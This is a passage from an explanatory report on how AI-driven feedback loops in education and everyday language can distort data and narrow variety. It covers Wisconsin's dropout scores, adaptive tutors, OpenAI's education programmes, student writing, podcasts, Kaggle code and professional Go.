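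The estimate combines any benefit from extra help with any harm from the label, so a small total effect could result from a benefit and a harm that partly cancel out. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, objected that listing children as high risk means "you're already labeling them". Interviews with former pupils cannot show how common such harm was.

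Results elsewhere are mixed. In a randomised trial that Perdomo and colleagues cite, about half of 73 Midwestern schools adopted an early warning system. After a year those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but suspensions and low grades were no less common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. That programme combined the data with a set way of advising students, so the advice may have contributed as much to the gain as the predictions did.

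Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues built one model using only facts about schools and districts, and another that added each pupil's own record. Of the 11% of pupils whom the first model rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for the second. The researchers argue that either model would have directed help equally well, because both groups had plenty of room to benefit. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach was much easier to act on. It would miss some struggling pupils in strong schools, but it would weaken the feedback loop, because a district's budget or average income hardly changes when one pupil gets extra tutoring.

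In October 2023, Wisconsin DPI told districts it was pausing the scores and a similar system for college and career readiness while it explored tools that would meet schools' current needs.

### Retraining without a record of the help

Until then, Wisconsin's loop was closed, meaning that graduation results the scores may have influenced went into later scores. Every year, DPI trained new models on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. The models for eighth-graders in 2020–21 used pupils who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. The first available scores date from 2013–14, so schools could see scores for at least three of the five groups. The effect of a score took five years to reach the next model.

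DPI knew each pupil's record and whether the pupil graduated. But as Liu and colleagues point out, it gave schools no rules for acting on a score and did not systematically record what they did. That makes it hard to tell how much any extra help raised graduation rates. If 70% of pupils with a certain record graduate, the help may have done nothing. It may also be that 60% graduate without help and 80% with it, and half of them got it, or that the rates are 50% and 75%, and four-fifths got it. A model trained on the results would predict 70% in all three cases. But if the budget for help ran out, the true rate would be 70%, 60% or 50%, respectively.

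Liu and colleagues give a medical example in which a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk because the hospital had treated them more intensively. A hospital that acted on the rating could have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. The researchers caught the error because they could inspect the model's rules.

A better model would make two predictions for each pupil, one with help and one without. To train it, DPI would need to know which pupils got help. It would need data on similar pupils who did not, which is impossible to get if schools help everyone they flag. It would also need records of whatever staff relied on when choosing pupils, such as a worrying conversation with a counsellor. The comparison at the cut-off avoids the last two problems, but it measures only the effect of the label on pupils near the cut-off.

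Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, found that when a model is repeatedly retrained in this way, its scores can settle at values that account for the interventions they lead to, or alternate between two values, as the forecasts did in the remedial lessons example. The model's performance can get worse even as the methods for fitting it improve.

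With Wisconsin's schedule, the alternation could be slow enough to miss. Suppose 70% of a group of pupils graduate without help and 90% with it, and schools help everyone whose predicted rate is below 78.5%. At first the model predicts 70%, so schools help and 90% graduate. Those results start to enter the model after five years. Two years later, three of the five year groups in the training data have had help, so the prediction rises to 82% and the help stops. The help returns after another seven years, once enough poor results have accumulated. An evaluator with ten years of data might see only one change and take it for a policy decision.

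The example exaggerates the effect. If help added just 5 points, the swing could affect only pupils whose chance of graduating without help was between 73.5% and 78.5%. Schools also use the scores in different ways, which would make the swing even less distinct.

### What an adaptive tutor does not observe

An early warning system records whether every pupil graduated, whereas an adaptive tutor records answers only to the questions it selected, and many tutors stop asking about a topic once a pupil seems to know it. *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models* (Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek, 2016) shows how both practices distort what a developer can learn from the tutor's log.

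Researchers simulated pupils with a standard model of learning, in which a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't and may acquire it after any question. They then tried to recover the model's four settings from the pupils' answers. When every pupil answered 20 questions, the estimates were close to the true values. When pupils stopped after three correct answers in a row, as many tutors allow, the estimates were badly wrong.

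| | True value | Estimate when everyone answers 20 questions | Estimate when pupils stop after three correct in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows the skill | 25% | 27% | 72% |
| Learns it after a question | 8% | 8% | 23% |
| Knows it but answers wrongly | 12% | 10% | 52% |
| Doesn't know it but guesses correctly | 30% | 27% | 15% |

*Simulation by Pelánek and colleagues.*

The developer's model of learning was right, but its record was distorted because the pupils who kept making mistakes answered the most questions. A curriculum designer who trusted the last column would think that nearly three-quarters of pupils arrive knowing the topic, and might cut it from the course.

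When pupils decide for themselves when to stop, the log can instead overstate learning. Pelánek and colleagues imagine two groups who never improve, one answering 50% of questions correctly and the other 80%. If the groups are equal in size, the average is 65%. If most of the weaker pupils then give up, so that they make up only a fifth of those remaining, the average rises to 74% although nobody has learned anything.

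The way developers test a tutor can hide such errors. Suppose some pupils answer at random and are right half the time, but must get three answers in a row right before they can stop. The last three answers of every pupil who finishes are then correct. If a developer tests models on those answers, a model that predicts 70% success will beat one that predicts the true 50%. Pelánek (2018), in *The details matter*, names the choice of test data as one of three issues that can change the result of such comparisons. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026) examines the finding that pupils learn at strikingly similar rates, and reports that estimates of how much pupils differ also depend on which practice records researchers include. A developer who accepted that pupils learn at similar rates might see little reason to give some pupils more time than others.

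The second distortion comes from the choice of questions. Suppose the algebra tutor offers problems that require an explanation only to pupils who are fluent in computation. Some pupils who calculate slowly might explain Jana's mistake very well, but the tutor never gives them the problem, so its log contains no evidence against the rule. Pelánek and colleagues make the same argument about any mistaken prerequisite. Pupils who can do topic B but not topic A would show that A is not really needed for B, but a tutor that enforces the prerequisite never gives them B to try.

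In *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek gave 5,000 simulated pupils 50 questions each from a bank of 200 that covered two skills. One tutor used a model that sorted the questions correctly by skill, and another used a model that put 50 of them in the wrong group. When the second tutor chose the questions, the two models predicted the answers almost equally well, so its error was hard to detect from its own data. The correct model predicted better on data that other models had collected.

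Choosing questions well also hides differences between models. When a perfect model chose the questions, even a model that made the same prediction for every pupil and question predicted answers about as well as the others. The perfect model had given pupils questions that were neither too easy nor too hard, and answers to those are the hardest to predict. Nižnan and colleagues therefore expect accuracy scores to get worse as tutoring systems improve. If a company tried two systems in different schools and kept the one that better predicted the answers of the pupils who used it, it might keep the one that chose worse questions.

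Data from real pupils show the same dependence. Pelánek and colleagues randomly assigned users of a geography website to four versions, which differed in whether they chose the questions and the wrong answer options at random or to suit the user. Each version collected at least 200,000 answers. Estimates of how hard each question was depended much more on how the data were collected than on how they were analysed, and the ranking of two simple models of pupils reversed between datasets.

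### Where the comparison with recommender systems fails

Designers of recommender systems, which choose films, news or products for users, face a similar problem. A film service can learn viewers' opinions only of films it has offered. If the first few viewers dislike a film, the service may stop showing it and never learn that others would have enjoyed it. Pelánek and colleagues draw on research that treats choosing news stories and advertisements as a balance between exploitation, which means offering what has done best so far, and exploration, which means offering something uncertain to learn about it. They suggest that tutors choose some questions at random from a sensible set, which might barely affect pupils' experience.

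The analogy with film recommendation works well for missing data but poorly for goals. A viewer who finishes a film probably liked it, but a pupil who finishes ten easy problems may have learned nothing. A film service can also treat a viewer's taste as fairly stable, whereas a tutor is supposed to change what the pupil knows, which makes its earlier estimates out of date. Exploration is also more difficult in teaching. An unsuitable film wastes an evening, but a problem that a pupil lacks the groundwork for may put the pupil off the subject, and most courses need to move from easier work to harder.

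Unlike film services, schools can check an AI tutor's estimates against outside evidence such as examinations. But this helps only if someone compares the results with the tutor's log and has the power to change the tutor.

### OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system for making that comparison, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with Estonia's University of Tartu and a research centre at Stanford University. One purpose is to "create a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes".

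| Part | What it does | How it could influence later teaching |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Set the model's default behaviour in plain language, such as checking a learner's understanding | Staff can change them without retraining the model |
| Learning interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in real conversations, with identifying details removed, and label features such as error correction | They determine which exchanges count as learning |
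| Learning quality graders | Score each moment on whether learners reached their objective and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles | They define success |
| Longitudinal learning graders | Track the same learner's engagement, persistence and study strategies over time | They could reveal a slow decline that a single test would miss |
| Standardised measures | Test abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access, using instruments from outside OpenAI | They provide a check on the graders |

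*OpenAI's description of the parts; the last column is an inference from it.*

Schools can add exam results, attendance and classroom observations, which would give OpenAI much better evidence than the algebra tutor's record of completed problems. The outside exams matter most, because a model can't remove questions from them by choosing what to discuss.

However, the classifiers and graders can work only with conversations that take place. A pupil who stops asking about fractions disappears from the record, whether they understood the topic or gave up. Both cases would bias the results in the ways Pelánek and colleagues describe, although a study with a fixed group of pupils can limit the bias by testing everyone at the end. If the graders are language models, they may also prefer model-written text, as AI judges have in tests.

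OpenAI lists five abilities that the suite can track over time: recall, persistence, metacognition (planning and monitoring one's own study), productive engagement, and motivation that comes from the learner rather than the model. Each describes a single learner, so none measures whether pupils have become more alike. The suite already tracks whole cohorts, so OpenAI could add a measure of how much pupils' answers differ from one another.

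OpenAI built the suite after a trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides learners through a problem instead of giving them the answer. The trial randomly assigned more than 300 college students to study with ordinary web resources or with one of two versions of study mode. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in a microeconomics exam, but their neuroscience results were not distinguishable from the other group's. According to the theory of performative power, a firm can also learn to steer people deliberately by comparing two versions on live users. Whether such steering is good for pupils depends on which outcome the firm chooses to improve.

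### Estonia and other national programmes

OpenAI is testing the suite over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. They use ChatGPT through AI Leap, a national programme that aims to give every teacher and high-school student equal access to AI tools. OpenAI says the validation includes a randomised trial. If every school has access, it will be easier to compare versions of the tool than to compare pupils who have it with pupils who don't. Comparing pupils with and without the tool would be more useful for finding out whether AI makes them more alike, because comparing versions would miss any similarity that every version produced.

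*Introducing OpenAI's Education for Countries* (OpenAI, 2026) lists eight founding members of the programme: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates, and Italy's conference of university rectors. Singapore joined in May. OpenAI expects research in these countries to inform local policy and the design of future technology, so what it learns from Estonian teenagers could affect pupils elsewhere.

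OpenAI describes Estonia's education system as one of the strongest in the world, and acknowledges that results from one system rarely carry over to others. Changes that helped Estonian pupils might not help pupils with less experienced teachers or weaker reading. Rodemann and colleagues' warning about AI systems learning from people they have already changed also applies here. OpenAI says that each country should be able to define success for itself. If countries do so, and OpenAI adjusts the model separately for each, the programme might preserve differences between school systems that a single improved default would tend to reduce.

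In *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries*, OpenAI (2026) reported how widely teachers and pupils use these tools. In Jordan, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers have used an AI assistant called Siraj. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 active teachers sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. In an early university survey, more than nine in ten Slovak educators said they were more productive and saved around five hours a week.

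These figures show that teachers use AI heavily, but the effect on lessons depends on what they ask for, which the figures don't record. Models asked simply for practice problems mostly write computations, though they can often produce more demanding tasks on request. Thirty-four prompts a month could be requests for computation worksheets, careful requests for problems like Jana's, or requests for letters to parents. Sorting a sample of teachers' prompts by type would reveal more about narrowing than counting users.

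AI can also influence teaching without using any learning data. OpenAI reports that a team at Slovakia's Ministry of Education used AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, to draft revised professional standards for teachers and link them to the national framework for AI skills, doing in hours what would have taken months. Any tendencies in the model's output could spread further through these standards than through a worksheet for one class, because national standards can affect what every teacher in the country is expected to do. OpenAI does not report how much of the draft officials changed or whether the ministry adopted it.

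### Which pupils' data can return to a model

A company can train a later model on the text of pupils' conversations, or it can study the conversations and change the model's instructions, tests or training goals.

On the first, OpenAI's default excludes conversations in ChatGPT Edu, the product that Estonian and Kazakh schools use, but not those in personal accounts.

The default for school accounts does not settle the second question, because the suite's classifiers analyse real conversations and OpenAI could use the results to rewrite the system instructions without training on pupils' conversations. OpenAI's description of the suite does not specify whether improving models means changing instructions, training on conversations, or rewarding a model for high grades from the suite. The last would have the strongest effect, since training would push the model towards whatever kind of teaching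 the graders score highly.

The table shows where pupils' results or writing feed back into a system that assesses or teaches others. A loop is open if they do not feed back.

| Path | State of the loop |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin graduation results to later risk scores | Closed until October 2023, with a five-year delay |
| Taipei pilot pupils' records to the next year's tutor | Closed for one round, affecting the difficulty of problems but not the topics |
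| Estonian students' results to ChatGPT's behaviour | OpenAI's stated aim; method unknown |
| Conversations in ChatGPT Edu to model training | Open by default |
| Conversations in personal accounts to model training | Can close unless the user opts out; the share from pupils is unknown |
| Pupils' public writing to model training | Can close for any company; the amount is unknown |

The rules allow OpenAI to train on the conversations it is least able to interpret, which are those from pupils' personal accounts. In a school programme, it may have an exam result or a teacher's observation to show whether a conversation helped. When a pupil uses a personal account at home, it usually has only the conversation, and a pupil who copied the answer and left may look much like one who understood it.

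## Changes in what people write, say and play

Coursework is as hard to interpret as pupils' conversations with chatbots. Studies comparing coursework from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 measure large changes in the text but provide little evidence about the people who submitted it.

### Coursework

The University of Helsinki runs a free massive open online course (MOOC) on the ethics of AI, whose essay questions have stayed the same since late 2020. In *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025) analysed 56,878 essays by 3,582 people who took the course in English. They compared 21,869 essays from before ChatGPT with 22,227 written at least a year after its release. The average essay grew from 150 to 230 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks), with a sharp jump around March 2023. "Delve" and "foster" became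 more than ten times as common and "crucial" more than seven times, although "delve" still appeared only about 29 times per million tokens.

The subjects of the essays changed less. The researchers ran a topic model, which sorts texts into themes by the words that occur together, on the two assignments that gave students the most freedom, and found no meaningful change. The choice between synonyms narrowed in places. "Recommendation system" became four times as common, while "recommender system" fell to 15% of its earlier rate. A language model's preference could explain this change, but the news could explain others, such as a two-thirds rise in the use of "bias" in a course about AI ethics.

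Leppänen and colleagues also report that vocabulary within each essay became less varied, based on a fall from 0.617 to 0.577 in the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because words like "the" repeat. The figures imply roughly 93 different words in an essay of 150 tokens before ChatGPT and 133 in an essay of 230 afterwards. The later essays therefore used more different words, and the ratio can't show whether students' vocabulary narrowed.

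Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, left that ratio out for this reason. They studied 1,619 data analysis reports written between 2021 and 2025 in one introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University, where students chose among the same four datasets every term. They counted 66 features of grammar and style, such as first-person pronouns and nouns made from verbs. They then trained a statistical model to tell apart three kinds of text: student reports from 2021–22, articles by statisticians, and academic text by four language models. The model classified more than 99% of unseen texts correctly and never classified an early student report as a language model's work.

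The reports from 2024–25 moved towards a mixture of the other two groups, though few matched either one. The use of present participles, such as "highlighting", rose by 0.93 standard deviations, and average word length rose by 0.89. "Enhance" went from 14 uses to 122, and "underscore" from none to 35. The number of reports rose only slightly, from 691 to 758. At most 35 of the later reports contained "underscore", so a word's rise can indicate a change in a class's writing even when most of the reports don't contain that word.

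The style changed most at the beginning and end of the reports. The probability that the statistical model assigned to the early student style fell by 19% in the last fifth of a report but by only 4% in the middle fifth, where students describe their methods. Students may have asked chatbots for introductions and conclusions and written up the statistics themselves. If so, they got less practice in explaining why a result matters. Colando and colleagues did not compare the students' reports with one another, so their results show that the class moved towards a language model's style but not whether the students' writing became more alike.

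Neither dataset can distinguish pasted AI text from a change in how people themselves write. Leppänen and colleagues could not identify any particular essay as AI-written, and some students may have written in their own language and used a model to translate. Colando and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that students consulted chatbots while writing. They cite a 2024 survey of more than 95,000 American students, two-thirds of whom had used generative AI that academic year.

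The difference matters for the feedback loop because the fraction s in the earlier example about the length of explanations includes only a style that students have absorbed.

Counting words associated with ChatGPT also becomes a less reliable way to detect its use as students learn which words give them away. Colando and colleagues describe a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 reports by British psychology students. The use of eight such words rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, then fell in 2025, possibly because students were hiding their use of AI.

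### Unscripted speech

People can't paste text into a spontaneous conversation, so speech is a better test than writing of what they have absorbed. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that a program classified as unscripted, about 737,000 hours of talk. To find the words ChatGPT favours, they had OpenAI's models polish human texts and checked which words became more common.

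A word can become popular for many reasons, so the researchers estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT. Each estimate, called a synthetic control, was a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT does not favour, with the weights chosen so that the mixture closely followed the word's popularity before November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample across all subjects, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a clear margin. The rise disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates.

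Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it across subjects. By then newer models no longer used the word unusually often, and many people knew it as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than their controls. People can avoid a word once they recognise it, but they would find it harder to notice that a kind of maths problem had disappeared.

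Podcast speakers used more of the words that ChatGPT overuses, but they did not use fewer of the words it underuses, which is evidence against a loss of vocabulary. The podcasts show word choices becoming more alike, mainly among English-speaking hosts and guests, and the analysis does not cover their ideas or explanations. Some speakers may have picked up the words from colleagues or articles rather than from a chatbot, but that would also contribute to the feedback loop by spreading a model's wording to people who don't use it.

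Yakura and colleagues tested whether a chatbot directly influences people's word choice in an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with one. The researchers randomly chose which of two synonyms the chatbot used for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect was similar in size to what researchers see when two people talk.

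Yakura and colleagues conclude that AI developers can no longer treat human language as an independent anchor that keeps models from collapsing. Their evidence supports this for a few dozen words. It implies that s is above zero for wording, but an experiment lasting minutes and a fashion that partly reversed are not enough to estimate its size. For methods of explanation, s could be much larger or smaller.

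### Changes that began before ChatGPT

Yakura and colleagues had podcast data from before 2022, so they could check for existing trends. Many studies of writing have little or no earlier data, so older trends can look like effects of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) uses the full text of 14,262 papers, dating back to 1982, from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Words became longer and the papers harder to read, but the trend changed in the early 2020s, at or before the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT. Vocabulary became more varied by measures that adjust for text length. Papers did come to share more phrasing, but that increase began in 2021 and had disappeared by 2026.

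Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, asked whether scientists' English still carries traces of their first language. They trained models to guess from a paper's abstract which of eight language groups its author belonged to, and tested them on 1,200 papers about language technology. The better model was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of this drop had already appeared in papers from 2016 to 2022, when good machine translation became common, and the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. But when the researchers had current language models rewrite the abstracts, the traces faded more than they had over the whole period. Heavier use of AI could therefore speed up a convergence that started without it.

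These results cover academic writers, who face editors and reviewers. Kosch and colleagues report that Sourati and others analysed a more varied set of 880,000 texts from social media, news and science, and found that writing styles had become more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Both findings can be true if the effect on style is weaker in a field that already had strong conventions.

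### What people ask ChatGPT

Chatbot conversations offer another view because they show what people choose to bring up. Qiu and colleagues searched WildChat for early signs of the lock-in that their equations predict. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people held with OpenAI's models over a year on a site that mirrored ChatGPT.

A language model extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and the researchers arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad subjects near the trunk. To measure variety, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that held both. The score is 1 if only the whole tree contains both concepts in every pair, and 0 if the concepts in every pair are identical. The scale is logarithmic, so if each pair shared a branch of a thousand concepts in a tree of a million, the score would be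 0.5. Unlike a plain count of topics, the score treats two questions about different religions as closer than a question about religion and one about football.

Qiu and colleagues' main test covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. If people and models were narrowing each other's ideas, variety should fall over time, and it should fall faster after each switch to a new version of a model on the site, because OpenAI would have trained that version on newer human data.

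Variety in moral, political and religious concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell in both groups.

The version switches gave more consistent results. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches in the data. But for the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures showed a reliable downward bend, and one leaned upwards. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for each person's identity, language and stage of use. All six measures indicated less variety after a switch, but only two did so reliably, and these did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

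Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. Their method relies on everything else changing smoothly around a switch, and they say they could not remove every other influence and do not know why variety dropped. People may also have sent specialised work to GPT-4 and simpler work to GPT-3.5, though the researchers doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political concepts. The GPT-4 records have a four-month gap. OpenAI may never have trained on conversations from this site, so the analysis also relies on the site's users resembling ChatGPT's users in general.

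A change in trend when a new version replaces an old one can show that people responded to the model, which is one direction of the loop, but it can't show that the model learned from them. If a new version refused more political questions, people would ask fewer of them, and variety would fall even if OpenAI had trained the model on nothing they wrote. The researchers suggest that outsiders could get stronger evidence with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users.

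### Code that looks alike

Researchers who study prose struggle to tell a new idea from an old one in new wording. This is easier with computer code, since two programs can share a method while using different names and layouts. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 public submissions made between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a set of data.

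The random seed 42 shows how strongly a shared default can spread. Programmers can set a seed, the starting value for a program's random numbers, to get the same result on every run. Any number would do, but 42 was already a favourite because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of submissions that set a seed used 42. That share had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month and then rose by about 1.2 a month, reaching 91.9% in May 2026.

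To compare whole programs, Burtch first hid the seeds and removed comments. He then measured wording by the words and word pairs in the code, and approach by embeddings from a model trained to find code that does a similar job. He checked the method on invented programs that combined five approaches with five ways of naming things. The wording measure put programs that used the same names close together, and the embeddings did the same for programs with the same approach.

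Submissions to the same contest grew more alike in wording after ChatGPT's release, but not in approach. The estimated number of independent directions in which wording varied fell from 33 by about 0.16 a month relative to its earlier trend, while the estimate for approach stayed at about 25. Wording also grew more alike among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, so newcomers who relied on AI did not cause the change.

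The evidence that approaches stayed varied is good but not conclusive. The average distance between submissions' approaches fell by an estimated 0.0007 a month relative to the earlier trend. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, which includes the 0.0017 fall measured for wording. Contests in which more of the code comments looked AI-written also had slightly more similar approaches, but this link was about half as strong as the one for wording and did not appear in the count of directions.

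Burtch argues that people make the choices they care about themselves and leave the rest to the model. Variable names, data loading and plotting converged most, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge at all. He cites a randomised experiment in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas. On this account, pupils keep their own method when they ask a chatbot to tidy up a proof, but not when they ask it to write one.

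Kaggle contestants have unusually strong reasons to keep control, because they are ranked against others using the same tools. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work where nobody gains by being different. Similarity may also do harm that no single contestant sees. In contests with more similar submissions, scores fell further when the site moved from its public test data to hidden data. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if many contestants had made the same mistake.

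### A similarity score that tracks length

Most studies of whether writing has become more similar use the average cosine similarity between text embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that this score can change just because texts get longer or shorter.

Some models produce an embedding by averaging one list of numbers per token, which can make unrelated texts score as more similar when they are longer. As a simplified example, suppose each token's list is the sum of a part common to all text, with squared length 1, and a part of its own that points in a random direction, with squared length 10. Averaging keeps the common part and shrinks the random part, so two unrelated texts of k tokens have a similarity of about 1/(1 + 10/k). That is 0.50 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.94 for texts of 150.

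Liu and Shu found that comment length had skewed one of Liu's own earlier studies, which used six million comments from two political forums on Reddit. That study reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022 than their earlier trend predicted. It measured similarity with DeBERTa, a language model that was not trained to compare sentences. Average similarity was 0.904 when Liu and Shu cut the comments to 10 words and 0.968 when they cut the same comments to 150, a difference eight times the size of the reported effect. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. As the comments got shorter, their measured similarity fell, which looked like growing variety. When the fall ended, it looked like a turn towards uniformity.

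To check this, the researchers replaced every comment with a randomly chosen one of about the same length, regardless of author or date. These scrambled comments reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. After correcting for length, the researchers found no reliable difference with any of the three embedding models. The corrected data suggest that conservatives' and liberals' comments grew more similar between 2019 and 2022 and stopped converging before ChatGPT appeared.

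Answers on two large technical sites in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, became longer after ChatGPT's release. The standard score for similarity between answers also jumped, but it jumped at least as much for scrambled answers of the same lengths, so the added length could explain the rise. A researcher relying only on that score would have reported that AI was making technical writing uniform.

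Liu and Shu then reviewed 31 studies that use such scores and rated 10 of them as exposed to the problem. These were 6 of the 12 studies that follow texts over time and 4 of the 19 that compare groups at one time. As far as Liu and Shu could verify, none of the 12 studies over time had adjusted the similarity score for length. An exposed study may still be right, since the rating covers only its method. But the review weakens claims that forums, reviews or admissions essays have become more alike since 2022, if those claims rest on average similarity alone.

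The randomised experiments are less vulnerable to this criticism. Liu and Shu reanalysed Doshi and Hauser's 293 stories, and the stories by people who had seen an AI idea were still more alike under all three embedding models. Random assignment does not completely remove the length problem, because AI help can itself lengthen a text, and it made these stories 10% to 17% longer. With length held constant, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The month-long study of Chinese students needs the same check before anyone relies on its similarity gap at day 30. Tan and colleagues' finding about the share of computation problems does not depend on embeddings, so the criticism does not affect it.

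Researchers often subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding, to remove what all the texts have in common, and then rescale the results to the same magnitude. This correction can do more harm than the problem it is meant to fix. On Doshi and Hauser's stories, it reversed the finding, making the AI-assisted stories appear more varied. Those stories were closer to the average, so subtraction left their embeddings with very small values, and rescaling magnified what was mostly noise. Burtch's distance scores use both steps. His count of independent directions leaves out the rescaling, so it supports his claim about approach more strongly, but he does not adjust either measure for the length of the code.

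### Go after AlphaGo

Many of these measurement problems don't arise in the board game Go, because it is clear whether two moves are the same. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and from 2017 professionals could study with programs stronger than any human. Historians and websites keep records of the moves in professional games, so researchers can track how professionals' play changes when they can learn from stronger programs.

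Professional Go players began to play better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used the program KataGo to rate 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 by comparing each with the program's best choice. Move quality barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also became more original. After AI arrived, the first move in a game to produce a sequence nobody in the records had played came earlier. Such moves had scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves at the same stage of a game, and the gap shrank to 0.09.

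The players did more than memorise the program's moves. The roughly 60% of their moves that differed from its first choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game has reached a position that no one has seen before, and replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. Imitation was still strongest at the start of the game. *PGD* (2022), a dataset of professional games, shows that after 2016 players matched the program's preferred moves far more often in the first 50 moves, with a much smaller rise later in the game.

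Corner openings in professional Go became much more alike after a strong program became public in February 2017. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in a corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Players have refined these patterns over centuries so that neither side comes out ahead. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of those played. After the program's release, their share rose to 37%. The chance that two randomly chosen corners would show the same pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

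The best Go players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 67% of those begun by the top tenth of players and 53% of those begun by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that weaker players get less from a program that recommends moves without explaining them. If the same is true of pupils, an AI tutor that explains its answers well could lead weaker pupils to converge on one method more than a Go program does with weaker players.

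In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. The variety of openings had already been declining as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Youngblood and colleagues date the peak in variety to the early 1980s and warn against treating a burst of novelty as lasting change.

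These researchers counted different things, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Study | What it compares | Change after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | The whole sequence of moves in a game | Players leave known sequences earlier |
| Choi and colleagues | Eight moves in one corner | Four patterns grow from 8–13% to 37% of play |
| Beheim | The first two moves of a game | A modest and brief disruption |

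Go players can combine a few standard corner patterns in many ways and orders across the board's four corners, so whole games can be new while their parts become more alike. The first two moves can also stay much the same while the next six change. Similarly, a collection of school essays could look varied overall even if most of them used the same few arguments.

Later records suggest that AI has changed more in Go than the variety of openings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses games from 1980 to 2026 to measure how strongly the fates of different areas of the board depend on one another. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained positions in which these links are stronger, closer to those in the programs' own games. Choi and colleagues found that, with AI's help, players spent less time on opening patterns and more on the harder problems of later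 stages, where preparation with a program helps least.

*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) groups amateur players on an online chess platform by how much AI feedback they had used, and finds that groups that had used more of it played a smaller variety of openings (a correlation of −0.59). Players who seek out feedback may differ in other ways, so the correlation alone does not show that the feedback caused the difference.

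Go also differs from the feedback loop in schools. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but later programs learned without any, so what professionals play now does not affect what those programs recommend. Corner play converged because many people consulted similar programs, and this did not require the programs to learn from them. Players also had an independent check on the advice that a history class would lack, because worse patterns lose games.

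## Safeguards and how well they are tested

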